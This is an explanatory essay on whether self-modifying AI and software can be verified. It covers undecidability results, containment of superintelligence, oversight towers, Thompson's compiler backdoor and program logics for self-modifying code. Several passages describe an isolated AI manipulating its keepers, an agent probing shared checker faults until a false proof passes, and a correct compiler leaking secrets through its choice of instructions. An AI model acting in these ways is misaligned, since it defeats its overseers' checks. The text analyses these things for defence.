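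Only a limit on universal gates remains, like the one Moser and colleagues prove. Gumbau Mezquita notes that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the update rule to a fixed set of permitted changes. He adds that this restriction gives up some capacity for self-improvement, but his theorem doesn't measure how much. Both counters are toy examples, and finding an invariant would be much harder for an agent that rewrites large parts of its own code. If the agent can rewrite itself into anything, there may be no invariant to find, because the agent may not stay safe.

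The preprint also considers verifiers that check a program's outputs on finitely many inputs at each stage and approve it if those outputs are correct. Such a verifier can approve every version of a system even if every version is unsafe, because version t can behave well on the inputs checked at stage t and badly on all others. Gumbau Mezquita extends this fair warning about testing to every verifier that finishes in finite time, arguing that no algorithm can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a verifier can also read the program's code, which is how the heater proof covered every reading.

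### Arbitrary agents

Similar arguments about AI agents in general are older. Jilk describes an agent as a policy that chooses each action based on everything the agent has observed and done so far. A set of rules classifies these histories as good or bad, and after any good history there must be at least one action that keeps the history good. He uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it always follows the rules, a result he calls unsurprising.

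In response, he proposes placing a program, which he calls a deontological governor, between the agent and the machinery it controls. The governor receives the history and the agent's next proposed action. It passes the action on if the rules allow it, and otherwise substitutes one they allow. It therefore never has to predict what an arbitrary program will do. An engineer could verify the governor once, and the proof would still hold after the agent had learned or rewritten its own code, provided the agent could not tamper with the governor.

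This only works if the governor can always tell whether an action is allowed, which is hard when the action is building a successor. If a rule permitted only successors that follow the rules, the governor would have to decide whether an arbitrary program follows them, which is the problem it was supposed to avoid. Jilk suggests requiring every successor to use the same governor, so that the governor could check for a known component instead of predicting behaviour. The successor would also need the same kinds of input and output, with the same meanings. Jilk is unsure whether an algorithm could always decide which actions amount to installing a governor. He also points out that rules about actions do not guarantee good consequences in the physical world.

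*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper describes a program that runs a calculation and then harms people. As in the heater controller example, the harm occurs only if the calculation finishes, so an algorithm that could recognise every harmful program would solve the halting problem.

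This result is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms humans. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a machine able to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way.

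*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, disputes this step. It argues that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Likewise, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. The paper goes too far, however, in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Nobody designed the three-line 3n + 1 program to be difficult, yet whether it always stops is an open question.

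The ability to run any computation also does not imply the ability to cause any effect. A web browser runs scripts written by strangers, and those scripts can carry out any computation that fits in memory, but the browser is designed to keep them from reading the user's files. If a simulated program has no way to reach the harmful operation, the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues no longer applies to it. They also warn, among other concerns, that an isolated superintelligence could manipulate the people who talk to it. That may be a good reason to doubt that containment would work, but it does not depend on the halting problem.

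Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to an arbitrarily small positive number. That rate has to be an average over many programs, because even a randomized gate has at least a one-in-three chance of error on some program, as Moser and colleagues showed for improvements.

### Machines built to halt

If the difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, designers could build only programs that always halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. Its main example is an ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers, which always halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input is L bits long, a verifier could run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and check each output with a judge, a program that decides whether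 an output is acceptable. Melo and colleagues describe the problem as decidable but intractable. A 300-bit input has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

They prefer to check each output as it occurs. The judge examines the output before it leaves the system and replaces it with a harmless default if it is unacceptable. This is close to Jilk's governor, and it avoids the enormous enumeration. However, the judge itself must be correct, and the network must finish computing, because otherwise the judge has no output to examine.

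For agents that call a language model in a loop, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest limits of around 2⁸⁰ steps, compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states of a megabit of memory. At a billion steps per second, 2⁸⁰ steps would still take about 38 million years.

Guaranteed halting does not by itself make safety decidable, despite the paper's title. Take a program that receives a number n, runs some calculation for up to n steps, and outputs "unsafe" if the calculation has finished by then and "safe" otherwise. The program halts on every input. But it outputs "unsafe" for some n if and only if the calculation eventually ends, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it is always safe. The neural network avoids this problem because its input has a fixed length. A fixed limit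 on running time would also be enough, since a program that stops within a thousand steps can read at most a thousand symbols of its input.

Gumbau Mezquita bases his objection to finite checking on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. It implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure, although an algorithm can check any one structure. He treats each possible hardware configuration as a structure and argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee for all of them. His argument depends on the configurations having no size limit. If every successor has to fit into a gigabyte of memory, there are finitely many configurations and the problem is decidable.

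Verifying a finite system may still be intractable. Gumbau Mezquita shows that even for one finite structure, some specifications are as hard to check as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast way to check them. Chess has finitely many positions, around 10⁴⁴ by his figure, but no computer could work through them all. He acknowledges that the hardness result is about the worst case. The seL4 kernel runs on machines with far more possible states than chess has positions, and its developers proved it correct by reasoning about invariants instead of examining the states one by one.

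### What each assumption does

The impossibility results for gates require several assumptions to hold at once. The table shows what becomes possible if a designer drops one and keeps the rest.

| Assumption | What dropping it restores | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The gate must judge arbitrary programs | A gate can be sound and complete for a suitable restricted class, such as the heater loop with any threshold. A proof can also cover every version that a particular update rule produces from a particular start. | The system cannot use programs outside the class, and someone has to find a class or an invariant that works. |
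| Programs may run for an unlimited time | Exhaustive simulation gives a sound and complete gate for what programs do within the limit, if the inputs are also limited. | The simulation may take too long, and the true score can fall while the bounded score rises. |
| The gate always answers | In the example of Moser and colleagues, a gate can accept every improvement on a program known to score 0, with no false acceptances. | The gate may never respond to other candidates. For a safety specification, running a candidate can reveal a violation but may never confirm that there is none. |
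| The gate makes no false acceptances | A gate that accepts everything is complete. | Unsafe programs get through. |
| The gate makes no false rejections | Sound gates exist, including gates that demand a proof. | A gate that demands proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. |
| Candidates can depend on the gate | Nobody can deliberately aim a candidate at the gate's weak point. | By Rice's theorem, a perfect gate for arbitrary programs is still impossible. |

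## Who verifies the verifier

A gate that judges only a restricted class of programs can be sound and complete on paper, but the gate is itself a program and may contain mistakes. So may any tool that someone uses to check the gate. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy builds a general argument on this regress:

1. A proof deserves only as much trust as the verifier that checked it.
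2. That verifier may be faulty, so it needs a verifier of its own, and so on without end.
3. Nobody therefore gets a complete guarantee of correctness, only a probability that rises with more checking.
4. An AI can itself serve as a verifier, so AI is unverifiable too.

He adds that the chain usually ends with a single human, whose reasoning nobody can verify with current technology. He concludes that AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

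### Certainty and useful proof

Step 1 is right, which is why the proof checker belongs in the trusted base. If a fault leads the checker to accept a wrong proof, it removes one reason for believing that a heater controller is safe, but it does not make the controller dangerous. A checker that crashes or rejects good proofs wastes time but does not mislead anyone.

Steps 2 and 3 show that no finite amount of checking gives absolute certainty. The same is true of a sum done on paper and, as Yampolskiy acknowledges, of his own argument, which he calls probably correct but not guaranteed to be. The regress doesn't rule out any level of confidence below certainty, and he expects probabilistic methods to provide as much assurance as people are willing to devote resources to.

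Step 4 is much weaker, because "unverifiable" can mean two things. If it means that nobody can be absolutely certain about a system, then AI is unverifiable whether or not it can act as a verifier, but so is the four-line heater controller. If it means that nobody can prove anything useful about a system, the step must assume that nobody can prove anything useful about a verifier. The regress does not establish this, and several verified proof checkers are counterexamples.

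Yampolskiy also quotes Gerwin Klein, who works on seL4, as saying that nobody can verify the safety of a system with truly unexpected behaviour, because nobody knows what it will do. That is true if every aspect of the behaviour is unexpected. But a programmer who can't predict any of a chess program's moves can still prove that they will all be legal.

### Fetzer's objection

The philosopher James Fetzer raised the regress in 1988, before the debate about AI, in an article claiming that program verification was impossible in principle. Paulson (2025) summarises his main argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. A running program is in the memory of a physical computer, so a proof about the program as a mathematical object cannot guarantee what the running program will do. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Fetzer accepts that proofs about an abstract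 machine pose no special difficulty. He argues that for a proof about a physical machine, people must ask how reliable the verifying program is, and this "invites a regress of relative verifications".

Paulson replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, came close to that view in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), a draft reply to Fetzer that describes the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases. But he accepts that a verified program can still fail if something in its trusted base, such as the compiler, is wrong. The developers of seL4 still test it, and according to Paulson they test the code that the proofs assume to be correct, configurations that the proofs leave out, speed, and whether the verified functions are the ones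 people intended.

McCarthy's draft uses an air traffic control program to distinguish two kinds of specification. The first relates the program's inputs to its outputs, such as when it clears an aeroplane to land. Whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The second concerns the program's effect, that the aeroplanes land safely, and proving it requires a theory of sensors, radios and pilots. For the heater, "switch off at any reading of 70 or more" is the first kind and "keep the water below 80 degrees" is the second. The proof of the second used assumptions about the sensor and the water, just as engineers use assumptions about the physical world to calculate whether a bridge will stand.

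McCarthy therefore calls verification a branch of applied mathematics. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted this description, so little remains of his objection beyond the point that every proof depends on its trusted base.

### Stopping at a small program

McCarthy gives two answers to the regress of verifiers. The verifier is a single program, so if many people rely on it, they can examine it very carefully. It can also check proofs about itself. He concedes that a self-check is not conclusive, since a faulty verifier might wrongly approve itself, but he thinks an accidental bug is unlikely to cause this.

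Engineers have made the first answer practical by keeping the checker small. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the usual arrangement, in which a large program searches for a proof and writes out every step, and a much simpler program checks the steps. The search program can be an AI agent or unreliable software running on a thousand machines, because a bad step will fail the check. In the proof assistant HOL Light, the code that must be correct for its theorems to be trustworthy is about 400 lines long. A sceptic can read those lines, or write another checker and run the same proofs through it.

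The regress thus leads from a big program to a small one, but the small program depends on other software. HOL Light runs on OCaml, a programming language whose source code takes up tens of megabytes. Davis and Myreen point out that developers usually assume such systems work, although these systems are far more complicated than the checkers they run.

### Two checkers that each miss one error in a thousand

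A second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each checker accepts one in every thousand faulty proofs. If their mistakes are independent, about one in a million faulty proofs will get past both.

Now suppose both checkers use the same arithmetic library, and a fault in it causes 100 of each checker's 1,000 mistakes. Both then accept the same 100 invalid proofs. Their remaining mistakes are independent and coincide on about one proof, so both checkers accept about 101 invalid proofs in total.

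| Mistakes caused by a shared fault | Faulty proofs per million that pass two checkers | That pass three |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 | about 0.001 |
| One in ten | about 101 | about 100 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the two checkers share only a tenth of their mistakes, the pair is about a hundred times worse than an independent pair. Adding more checkers with the same library barely helps. The probability of correctness, which Yampolskiy expects to rise with more checking, would level off until somebody replaced the library, so his argument is too optimistic in this respect.

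These figures also hold only if faulty proofs arrive at random. An AI agent that keeps submitting proofs until the checkers accept one may find the fault they share, and after that the average error rate no longer describes how often they accept faulty proofs.

### Checkers verified down to machine code

Jared Davis's proof assistant, Milawa, goes further than a small checker. Its core is 1,700 lines of Lisp. Davis and Myreen built Jitawa, a system for running Lisp that consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and includes a just-in-time compiler. They used another proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the core follows the logic, and that Jitawa runs the core correctly. Together, these proofs show that for any input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only theorems that are true in its logic.

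A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy the same specification. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running Milawa through its whole start-up sequence without an error.

Milawa modifies itself during that sequence. It begins with a simple proof checker, A, whose proofs must spell out every tiny step. A more powerful checker, B, accepts larger steps, so its proofs are shorter. Before Milawa switches to B, A must accept a proof that B approves only formulas that A could also have approved. Davis explains that B then verifies C in the same way, and so on up to the checker at level 11. Each new checker proves the same theorems as the old one, but more conveniently. The soundness theorem covers all of them because no replacement can take effect without a proof that the current checker accepts.

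The project took about four person-years and found two small bugs in the core, which many careful people had already read. One was a harmless omission from a table. The other let the core accept certain malformed definitions, though Davis and Myreen could not see how to derive a false theorem from them.

They list what a determined sceptic could still doubt:

- HOL4 could contain a bug, as could the compiler, operating system or hardware beneath it.
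- Their model of the processor could be wrong, or a real processor could be defective.
- Milawa relies on an operating system for input, output and protection from other programs, and on a 200-line C program that nobody verified.
- A definition could be wrong, so that the final theorem does not mean what they intended.

HOL4 also uses a stronger logic than Milawa, which matters because a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own logic sound.

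Seven years later, Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022), in *Candle*, presented a verified version of HOL Light. Candle runs on CakeML, a verified compiler for a language of the same name. They proved that every fact the machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic, HOL Light's logic. This guarantee covers one output channel, not lines a user's program prints that merely look like theorems. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, the channel prints to the ordinary output by default, and users can redirect it by editing a C file.

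Both teams did their proofs in HOL4, and Myreen worked on both. If someone checks a proof with both Milawa and Candle, a fault in HOL4 could undermine both checks, as a fault in the shared library could in the arithmetic example.

### Supervisors for supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita turns the regress into a theorem about scalable oversight, a research programme in which people use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, for example by having two of them debate. In his model, the systems form a tower, and each verifies the one below. Every supervisor can run any computation and modifies itself by a sometimes harmful rule of the kind his earlier theorem covers. He concludes that the top supervisor is always uncertified, however many levels the tower has.

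He gives supervisors this much power because he thinks a weaker one could inspect only part of the behaviour of the system below it and would miss violations elsewhere. He argues that a supervisor must be able to run any computation to represent everything that system might do, and is therefore a general AI itself.

But a program can run any computation without modifying itself, as an ordinary Python interpreter does. The argument doesn't explain why a supervisor must also rewrite its own code, and the theorem doesn't apply without that assumption. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can certify a single fixed system, so a fixed, verified checker could sit at the top of the tower. Milawa is also a counterexample to the informal idea behind the theorem. It replaces its own checker several times but remains sound because it accepts a replacement only with a proof. The theorem also repeats the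 step from "no algorithm works for every program" to "nobody can certify this one", which already failed for the counter that goes up in twos.

A proof checker can end the regress only for claims that someone has proved. If the top supervisor is a language model that judges whether another model's answers are honest, nobody has a proof that its judgements are correct. The lack of a specification and a proof is a good reason to worry about such a tower of supervisors, and a theorem about all possible programs adds little to that worry.

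### A clean compiler and a compromised program

A compiler translates the source code people write into machine code. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an older version has to translate each new one. Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), used this to show that a program can be compromised even when nobody can find anything wrong in its source code.

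Ken Thompson began with a harmless example. A C compiler must translate the symbol `\v` into character number 11, the vertical tab. A programmer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it, and installs the result. The source can then define `\v` as `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates the symbol to 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but it remains in the compiler's machine code, and each version compiles it into the next.

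The attack hides a trap in the same way:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password.
2. He made it recognise its own source as well, and insert both changes whenever it compiled itself.
3. He compiled this source and installed the resulting machine code as the official compiler.
4. He could then restore the original source, and the installed compiler would put both changes back every time.

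Thompson concludes that no amount of source-level checking protects people from untrusted code. A correct proof about the login program's source would still not rule out the secret password, because it assumes that the compiler is correct. The attack also shows the limits of McCarthy's remark about self-checking. Accidental bugs rarely make a program pass its own check, but Thompson designed this one to survive when the compiler compiled its own source.

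David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation describes a defence that uses a second, unrelated compiler. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's clean source, and the resulting compiler then translates the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no trap and always produces the same output for the same input, the final output should exactly match the suspect compiler's own machine code, so a difference is a warning. As with two proof checkers, the two compilers must be independent, because the defence would fail if both contained the same trap.

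### A compiler that verifiably compiles itself

Few verified compilers can compile themselves. CompCert, the best known, compiles C but is written in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. CakeML can compile its own source, and its developers did this inside HOL4, where each step of the translation is also a step in a proof. This produced the compiler's machine code and a theorem that the code behaves as the source prescribes. No older compiler translated the source, so none could insert Thompson's trap directly. An attacker would have to compromise HOL4 or the software beneath it so that HOL4 accepted a false theorem.

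A short induction shows that a correct compiler can safely keep compiling itself. Let S be the compiler's source, and suppose there is a proof that S is correct, meaning that every program it produces behaves like the source program it received. Let c₀ be machine code that behaves as S prescribes. When c₀ compiles S, it produces a new compiler, c₁. Since c₀ is correct, c₁ also behaves as S prescribes, so c₁ is correct too. The same reasoning applies to c₂, c₃ and every later version, so the original proof covers them all.

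If S is deterministic, however, repeating the process brings little improvement, because c₁ and c₂ are both the output that S prescribes for its own source and are therefore identical. Repeated improvement requires something like a compiler that tries many translations until time runs out and keeps the fastest. A faster version can try more translations in the same time, so it may produce a faster successor. The induction still works, because every translation the compiler may choose has the right behaviour. But if somebody adds a new kind of optimisation to the source, the new source needs its own proof.

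A compiler of this kind would be a useful test case for verified self-improvement. Companies already have strong reasons to want faster compilers, since compilers produce the code that runs AI systems in data centres. Correctness also has a clear definition for a compiler. The main difficulties would be proving properties of large parallel searches and choosing a strong enough specification.

### What a correct compiler can still leak

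The usual specification of a compiler is nondeterministic, meaning that it allows any translation that behaves like the source. This allows new optimisations, but it can also leak secrets. If an email server may list messages in any order, it could choose an order that depends on the boss's private inbox, and an employee who knew the encoding could read the secret from the order of their own messages. Similarly, a compiler that serves many customers could choose between two equivalent instructions to signal one bit of another customer's source code. Twenty such choices would reveal twenty bits, and every program it produced would still be correct.

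Requiring a single fixed output would prevent this, but it would also prevent the compiler from improving. A compromise is to define a set of safe, deterministic translation methods and let the compiler pick one without using any secret information. Its designers may not predict which method it picks, but its behaviour after that stays within limits they have already approved.

A side channel leaks information through something other than a program's official output. If the email server always gives the same answer but takes longer when the boss has more mail, the delay reveals something about the boss's inbox. Making the total time equal may not be enough, because another program on the same machine might be able to observe when the server writes to memory. A specification that covers only inputs and outputs doesn't rule out either leak.

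The induction over self-compilations preserves only the properties that the compiler's theorem covers. If the theorem leaves out timing, a later version could translate an encryption routine that always takes the same time into one whose running time depends on the secret key, and every version would still count as correct. Researchers have included timing in the specifications of some compilers and proved that those compilers add no such timing leaks.

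## Proving properties of code that rewrites itself

A proof about a program can cover code that changes. Many proofs cover only a fixed text, and the external-storage argument assumes that all of them do, but logic doesn't require it. A stored-program computer keeps its instructions in memory as numbers, and proofs about programs routinely deal with numbers that change. A prover can therefore treat the program's text as part of the machine's state and look for an invariant that covers code and data together.

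Myreen (2010), in *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, credits the idea to R. Gerth, who in 1991 proved small self-modifying programs correct by modelling all code as data. Gerth's programs were in a toy assembly language, and he doubted that the approach would scale.

### A heater that edits its own threshold

Suppose the heater controller has a button that makes it more cautious. Each pass through the loop with the button pressed lowers the threshold by one degree:

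```
1: r := sensor reading
2: if r < 70 then heater := on else heater := off
3: if button pressed then subtract 1 from the number in line 2
4: go to line 1
```

The machine instruction for the comparison in line 2 stores the 70 in one byte, which can hold any number from 0 to 255. Line 3 therefore overwrites part of that instruction. The original heater proof assumed that the processor runs only the original text, which stops being true the first time anyone presses the button.

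A new invariant can describe the text as well as the heater. At the start of every pass:

- memory holds lines 1, 3 and 4 as written above, and line 2 with some number k in place of 70;
- k is at most 70;
- if the heater is on, the latest reading was below 70.

All three conditions hold at the start, when k is 70 and the heater is off. Now suppose they hold before some pass. Line 1 takes a reading r. The processor then fetches line 2 from memory, and the first condition guarantees that this line is a comparison with k. The heater goes on only if r is below k, and k is at most 70, so r must be below 70 for the heater to go on. If the button is pressed, line 3 replaces k with k − 1, which should also be at most 70.

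But the proof fails here because subtracting 1 from a byte that contains 0 gives 255, not −1, which breaks the second condition. The program can actually reach this fault. Seventy passes with the button pressed lower the threshold to 0, and one more raises it to 255, after which the heater comes on at a reading of 85.

The fix is to make line 3 subtract only if the number in line 2 is above 0. Then k stays between 0 and 70, every step preserves the invariant, and the proof succeeds. It covers 71 program texts, and the engineer doesn't need to know when anyone will press the button.

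The proof still starts from a known text, but that text can change. In this example an engineer could also avoid self-modification by moving k into an ordinary variable, and the controller would switch the heater in the same way. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* (2019) cites a method by Bonfante and colleagues for rewriting any self-modifying program in their model as one that never modifies itself. So self-modification alone doesn't rule out an ordinary proof.

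The rewritten program may still differ in other ways. In *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code*, Morse and Kozsik (2026) point out that the classical equivalence doesn't cover timing, concurrency or the processor's internal state. They argue that these can reveal which version is running on a real machine. A proof about the fixed version therefore applies to what the self-modifying version computes, but not necessarily to how long it takes.

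### Putting the code into the conditions

Most logics for proving programs correct descend from one that Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, means that if condition P is true before the code C runs, condition Q is true afterwards. C is normally a fixed piece of text.

Magnus Myreen, who later worked on Milawa and Candle, built a version for x86 processors that lets the conditions include the code. On these processors, the hexadecimal byte 93 swaps the contents of two registers, small storage slots inside the processor. We can write this as a triple with 93 in the middle, or leave the middle empty and include "memory contains 93 at this address" in both P and Q. The two forms are equivalent, but the second allows Q to describe different code from P. For the repaired heater, a triple for line 3 with the button pressed could have "line 2 contains k,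 and k is above 0" as P and "line 2 contains k − 1" as Q.

Proofs in this style would be impractical if every write to memory required checking which instructions it might have changed, so Myreen uses separation logic, in which a condition can state that memory splits into parts that don't overlap. Its frame rule says that if a triple holds for code that uses one part of memory, it still holds when another part is present, and the code leaves that other part unchanged. An engineer who has proved that line 3 uses only the byte inside line 2 therefore doesn't need a separate proof that line 3 leaves the other lines unchanged.

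Real processors keep copies of recent instructions in a fast store called an instruction cache, so after a program changes an instruction in memory, the processor may still run the old copy. Suppose a technician's test routine writes 90 into line 2 while the heater is unplugged, and writes 70 back before anyone plugs it in. Memory now contains the right number, but the processor might still compare the reading with 90.

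Myreen's model of the processor accounts for the possibility that the instruction cache holds an old version of code that has since been modified. Before each instruction, the modeled cache may discard any entries and load any others from memory. This allows more behaviors than a real cache could have, and a proof must cover all of them. Intel's manual describes modified code as safe to run after a jump, but Myreen found the description ambiguous, so he assumed only that one particular kind of jump clears the cache.

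Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg had published a logic for self-modifying code three years earlier, in *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007). As Myreen describes it, their logic divides a program into blocks of instructions that may overlap, so two blocks can belong at the same address at different times. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The specification of each block says which instructions must be in memory when the block starts, and what must be true of the data.
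2. The prover shows that the block behaves correctly from any such state.
3. If the block ends by jumping to an address, the prover also shows that a block with a specification is present there, and that its starting conditions hold.
4. When every block passes, the program can never reach an instruction that the proof didn't cover.

In the heater, each value of k gives a different block at the address of line 2. Line 3 may replace one block with another, as long as the new block is also in the proof.

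Cai and colleagues formalised the logic in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, and verified many small programs for two kinds of processor, including some that generate code while they run. Unlike Myreen's theorems, theirs don't account for the instruction cache or guarantee that a program finishes. Myreen considers it very laborious to apply such a logic directly to larger programs, and he generated most of his machine code with a tool that proves its own output correct.

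### A compiler that patches its own output

A just-in-time compiler is a harder case than the heater because it writes instructions that nobody has seen when the proof is finished. Myreen verified two such compilers for a language with eight instructions, such as subtracting or swapping the top two values on a stack. One translates the whole program before running any of it. The other, an incremental compiler, translates each piece when the program first reaches it and then edits the code that led there.

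Suppose the first instruction of a program, number 0, is "if the top two values are equal, jump to instruction 6". The incremental compiler initially translates it like this:

```
   compare the top two values
   if they are equal, go to L
   call the code generator with the number 1
L: call the code generator with the number 6
```

The first time the values are unequal, the third line runs. The code generator translates the part of the program around instruction 1, stores the result at some address G, and overwrites the third line:

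```
   compare the top two values
   if they are equal, go to L
   jump to G
L: call the code generator with the number 6
```

The next time the values are unequal, the program goes straight to G. The new jump fits because it takes up five bytes, like the call it replaces. If the values are never equal, the last line never changes, so the final machine code depends on the input.

Myreen's invariant requires each of these places to contain either a call to the code generator with the right number or a jump to the address that a table lists for that instruction's translation. It also requires the table to be accurate and the code generator to be in memory. Running the translated code preserves the invariant, and so does replacing a call with a jump.

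A program with ten conditional jumps has twenty such places, each in one of the two forms, so there are up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. The addresses also vary with the order in which the program reaches each part. The proof covers all these cases without listing them, just as the heater proof covered every value of k.

Myreen proved that if a program in the small language runs successfully to its stop instruction, and there is enough memory, the compiled version also stops and leaves the same values on the stack. His proofs and their supporting tools take up 12,670 lines, including 8,182 reused from earlier work. The incremental compiler needed 2,550 new lines, about twice the 1,231 for the simpler one. He reports that the method exposed one-byte errors in the jump distances early in the design.

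On the one task that Myreen timed, code from the simpler version of the verified compiler ran almost as fast as optimised C. It found the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000 in 0.128 seconds, while the C program took 0.127. The compiler does no optimisation, so a less carefully written input program would have compared less well. To run the compiler, Myreen wrote a small C program that requests executable memory from the operating system, and that program belongs in the trusted base.

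Later compilers handled more realistic work. Myreen and Davis report that Jitawa, the Lisp system beneath Milawa, completed a 4-gigabyte proof when it consisted of 7,500 lines of machine code. The just-in-time compilers in web browsers also speculate. For example, they may generate fast code that assumes a variable always holds a whole number, and return to slower code if it doesn't. Barrière, Blazy and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Speculation and Deoptimization in a JIT Compiler*, proved optimisations of this kind correct, but not the step that generates machine code. Barrière, Blazy and Pichardie (2023), in *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT*, extended the proof to that step with a working prototype that runs the verified compiler CompCert during a program's execution and reuses its existing proofs.

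### Procedures kept in memory

Many programs store and replace whole procedures instead of individual instructions. An operating-system kernel does this when it loads a module, and an AI agent does it when it saves a script for later. Reus and Streicher study this in a very small language in *About Hoare Logics for Higher-order Store* (2005). The command `x := 'C'` stores the procedure C in x without running it, and `run x` runs whatever procedure x contains at that moment.

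One of their examples is a procedure that replaces itself. At first, x holds a procedure that adds 1 to y and then stores another procedure, S, in x:

```
S:  if z = 0 then do nothing
    else y := y + z;  z := z − 1;  run x
```

The main program runs x twice. If y starts at 10 and z at 3, the same command has two quite different effects:

| Moment | Procedure in x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first `run x` | add 1 to y, then store S in x | 10 | 3 |
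| After the first | S | 11 | 3 |
| After the second | S | 17 | 0 |

Reus and Streicher prove in general that if y starts at n and z at m, y ends at n + 1 plus the sum of the numbers from 1 to m. This is a partial correctness result, meaning that it holds whenever the program finishes. If z starts below zero, S calls itself forever, and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The conditions in this proof state which procedure x holds at each moment. Reus and Streicher acknowledge the drawback that the prover must know all the code in advance and carry it through the proof. Their language also cannot build a new procedure from old ones, so every procedure a program stores must already appear in its text. The heater's line 3 could not be written in this language, because it computes its new instruction from the old one.

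Schwinghammer, Birkedal and colleagues (2011), in *Nested Hoare Triples and Frame Rules for Higher-order Store*, describe a stored procedure by a contract instead of by its text. A condition can specify that a memory cell holds some procedure that turns any state satisfying P into one satisfying Q. They call this a nested triple because it is a Hoare triple inside the condition of another.

Their example is an iterator, a procedure that runs another procedure a given number of times. Cell c holds the count, cell f holds the procedure to repeat, and the iterator itself is in cell `it`:

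```
n := number in c
if n = 0 then do nothing
else run f;  c := n − 1;  run it
```

In the simplest version, the contract for f requires only that the procedure in f have no side effects. From this, Schwinghammer and colleagues prove that c holds 0 if the iterator finishes. The proof does not refer to the text of f, so it still holds when f contains a different procedure that meets the contract, including one written later. Another rule extends the result to procedures that do change memory but preserve some invariant, without a new proof of the iterator.

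Rules like this are easy to get wrong. Schwinghammer and colleagues found that the most natural way of combining nested triples with frame rules is unsound, meaning it lets people prove false statements, so they built a mathematical model to show that their own rules are sound. Reus, Charlton and Horsfall (2023) describe a partly automatic verifier built on nested triples in *Symbolic execution proofs for higher order store programs*. They give kernels that load and unload modules as an important example of the programs it is meant for.

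### A contract that refers to itself

The iterator calls itself through memory, so the contract for cell `it` must require `it` to hold a procedure that meets the same contract. In effect, a good procedure is one that behaves well when memory contains good procedures. Circular definitions can be meaningless, as when we define a program as good if and only if it is not good. Reus (2017), in *Hybrid Semantics for Higher-order Store*, gives the circularity of these contracts as the reason it is hard to show that rules for such programs are sound.

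One standard solution is step-indexing, which defines what it means for a procedure to be good for a limited number of steps. Suppose the heater controller is a procedure H, which makes one pass and then runs whatever is in cell f:

```
H:  r := sensor reading
    if r < 70 then heater := on else heater := off
    run f
```

Count each pass as one step. A procedure is good for n steps if it meets the following condition for every whole number j from 0 up to n − 1:

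**if the procedure starts while f holds a procedure that is good for j steps, it completes its first j + 1 passes and never leaves the heater on after a reading of 70 or more.**

This definition isn't circular, because being good for n steps depends only on being good for fewer steps. Every procedure is good for 0 steps, since there is no j to check. A procedure that is good for n steps is also good for any smaller number.

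We can now show that H is good for any number of steps. Take any j, and suppose f holds a procedure d that is good for j steps. H makes one pass, which is safe because H compares the reading with 70. If j is 0, the condition requires only that one pass. Otherwise H runs d, and f still holds d. Since d is good for j steps, it is also good for j − 1 steps, so the condition applies to d with j − 1 in place of j. Therefore d safely completes its first j passes, which with H's pass makes j + 1 safe passes.

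The argument assumes only that d is good for j steps, so it also works when f holds H itself. Since j can be any number, the controller runs safely forever. The argument still holds if someone replaces the procedure in f between passes, provided that the new one is good for every number of steps.

Schwinghammer and colleagues reach a similar result by a different method, using a model that defines distances between possible meanings of a specification. They let a specification refer to itself only inside a nested triple or a similar construction, which guarantees that it has exactly one meaning.

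### Finding the invariant automatically

In all these proofs, a person had to write the invariant by hand. *LTL Model Checking of Self Modifying Code* criticises the logic of Cai and colleagues for requiring this, and develops automatic checks instead. It describes a program as a finite set of rules that operate on a stack, where a step can also change the rules. It states the properties to check in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events, such as "after the alarm sounds, the heater stays off".

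Another automatic method is abstract interpretation. An analyser computes a set of states that is certain to include every state the program can reach, but may include others. Analysers usually start from a map of which instruction can follow which. A self-modifying program has no fixed map, so the analyser has to work out the possible code and data together.

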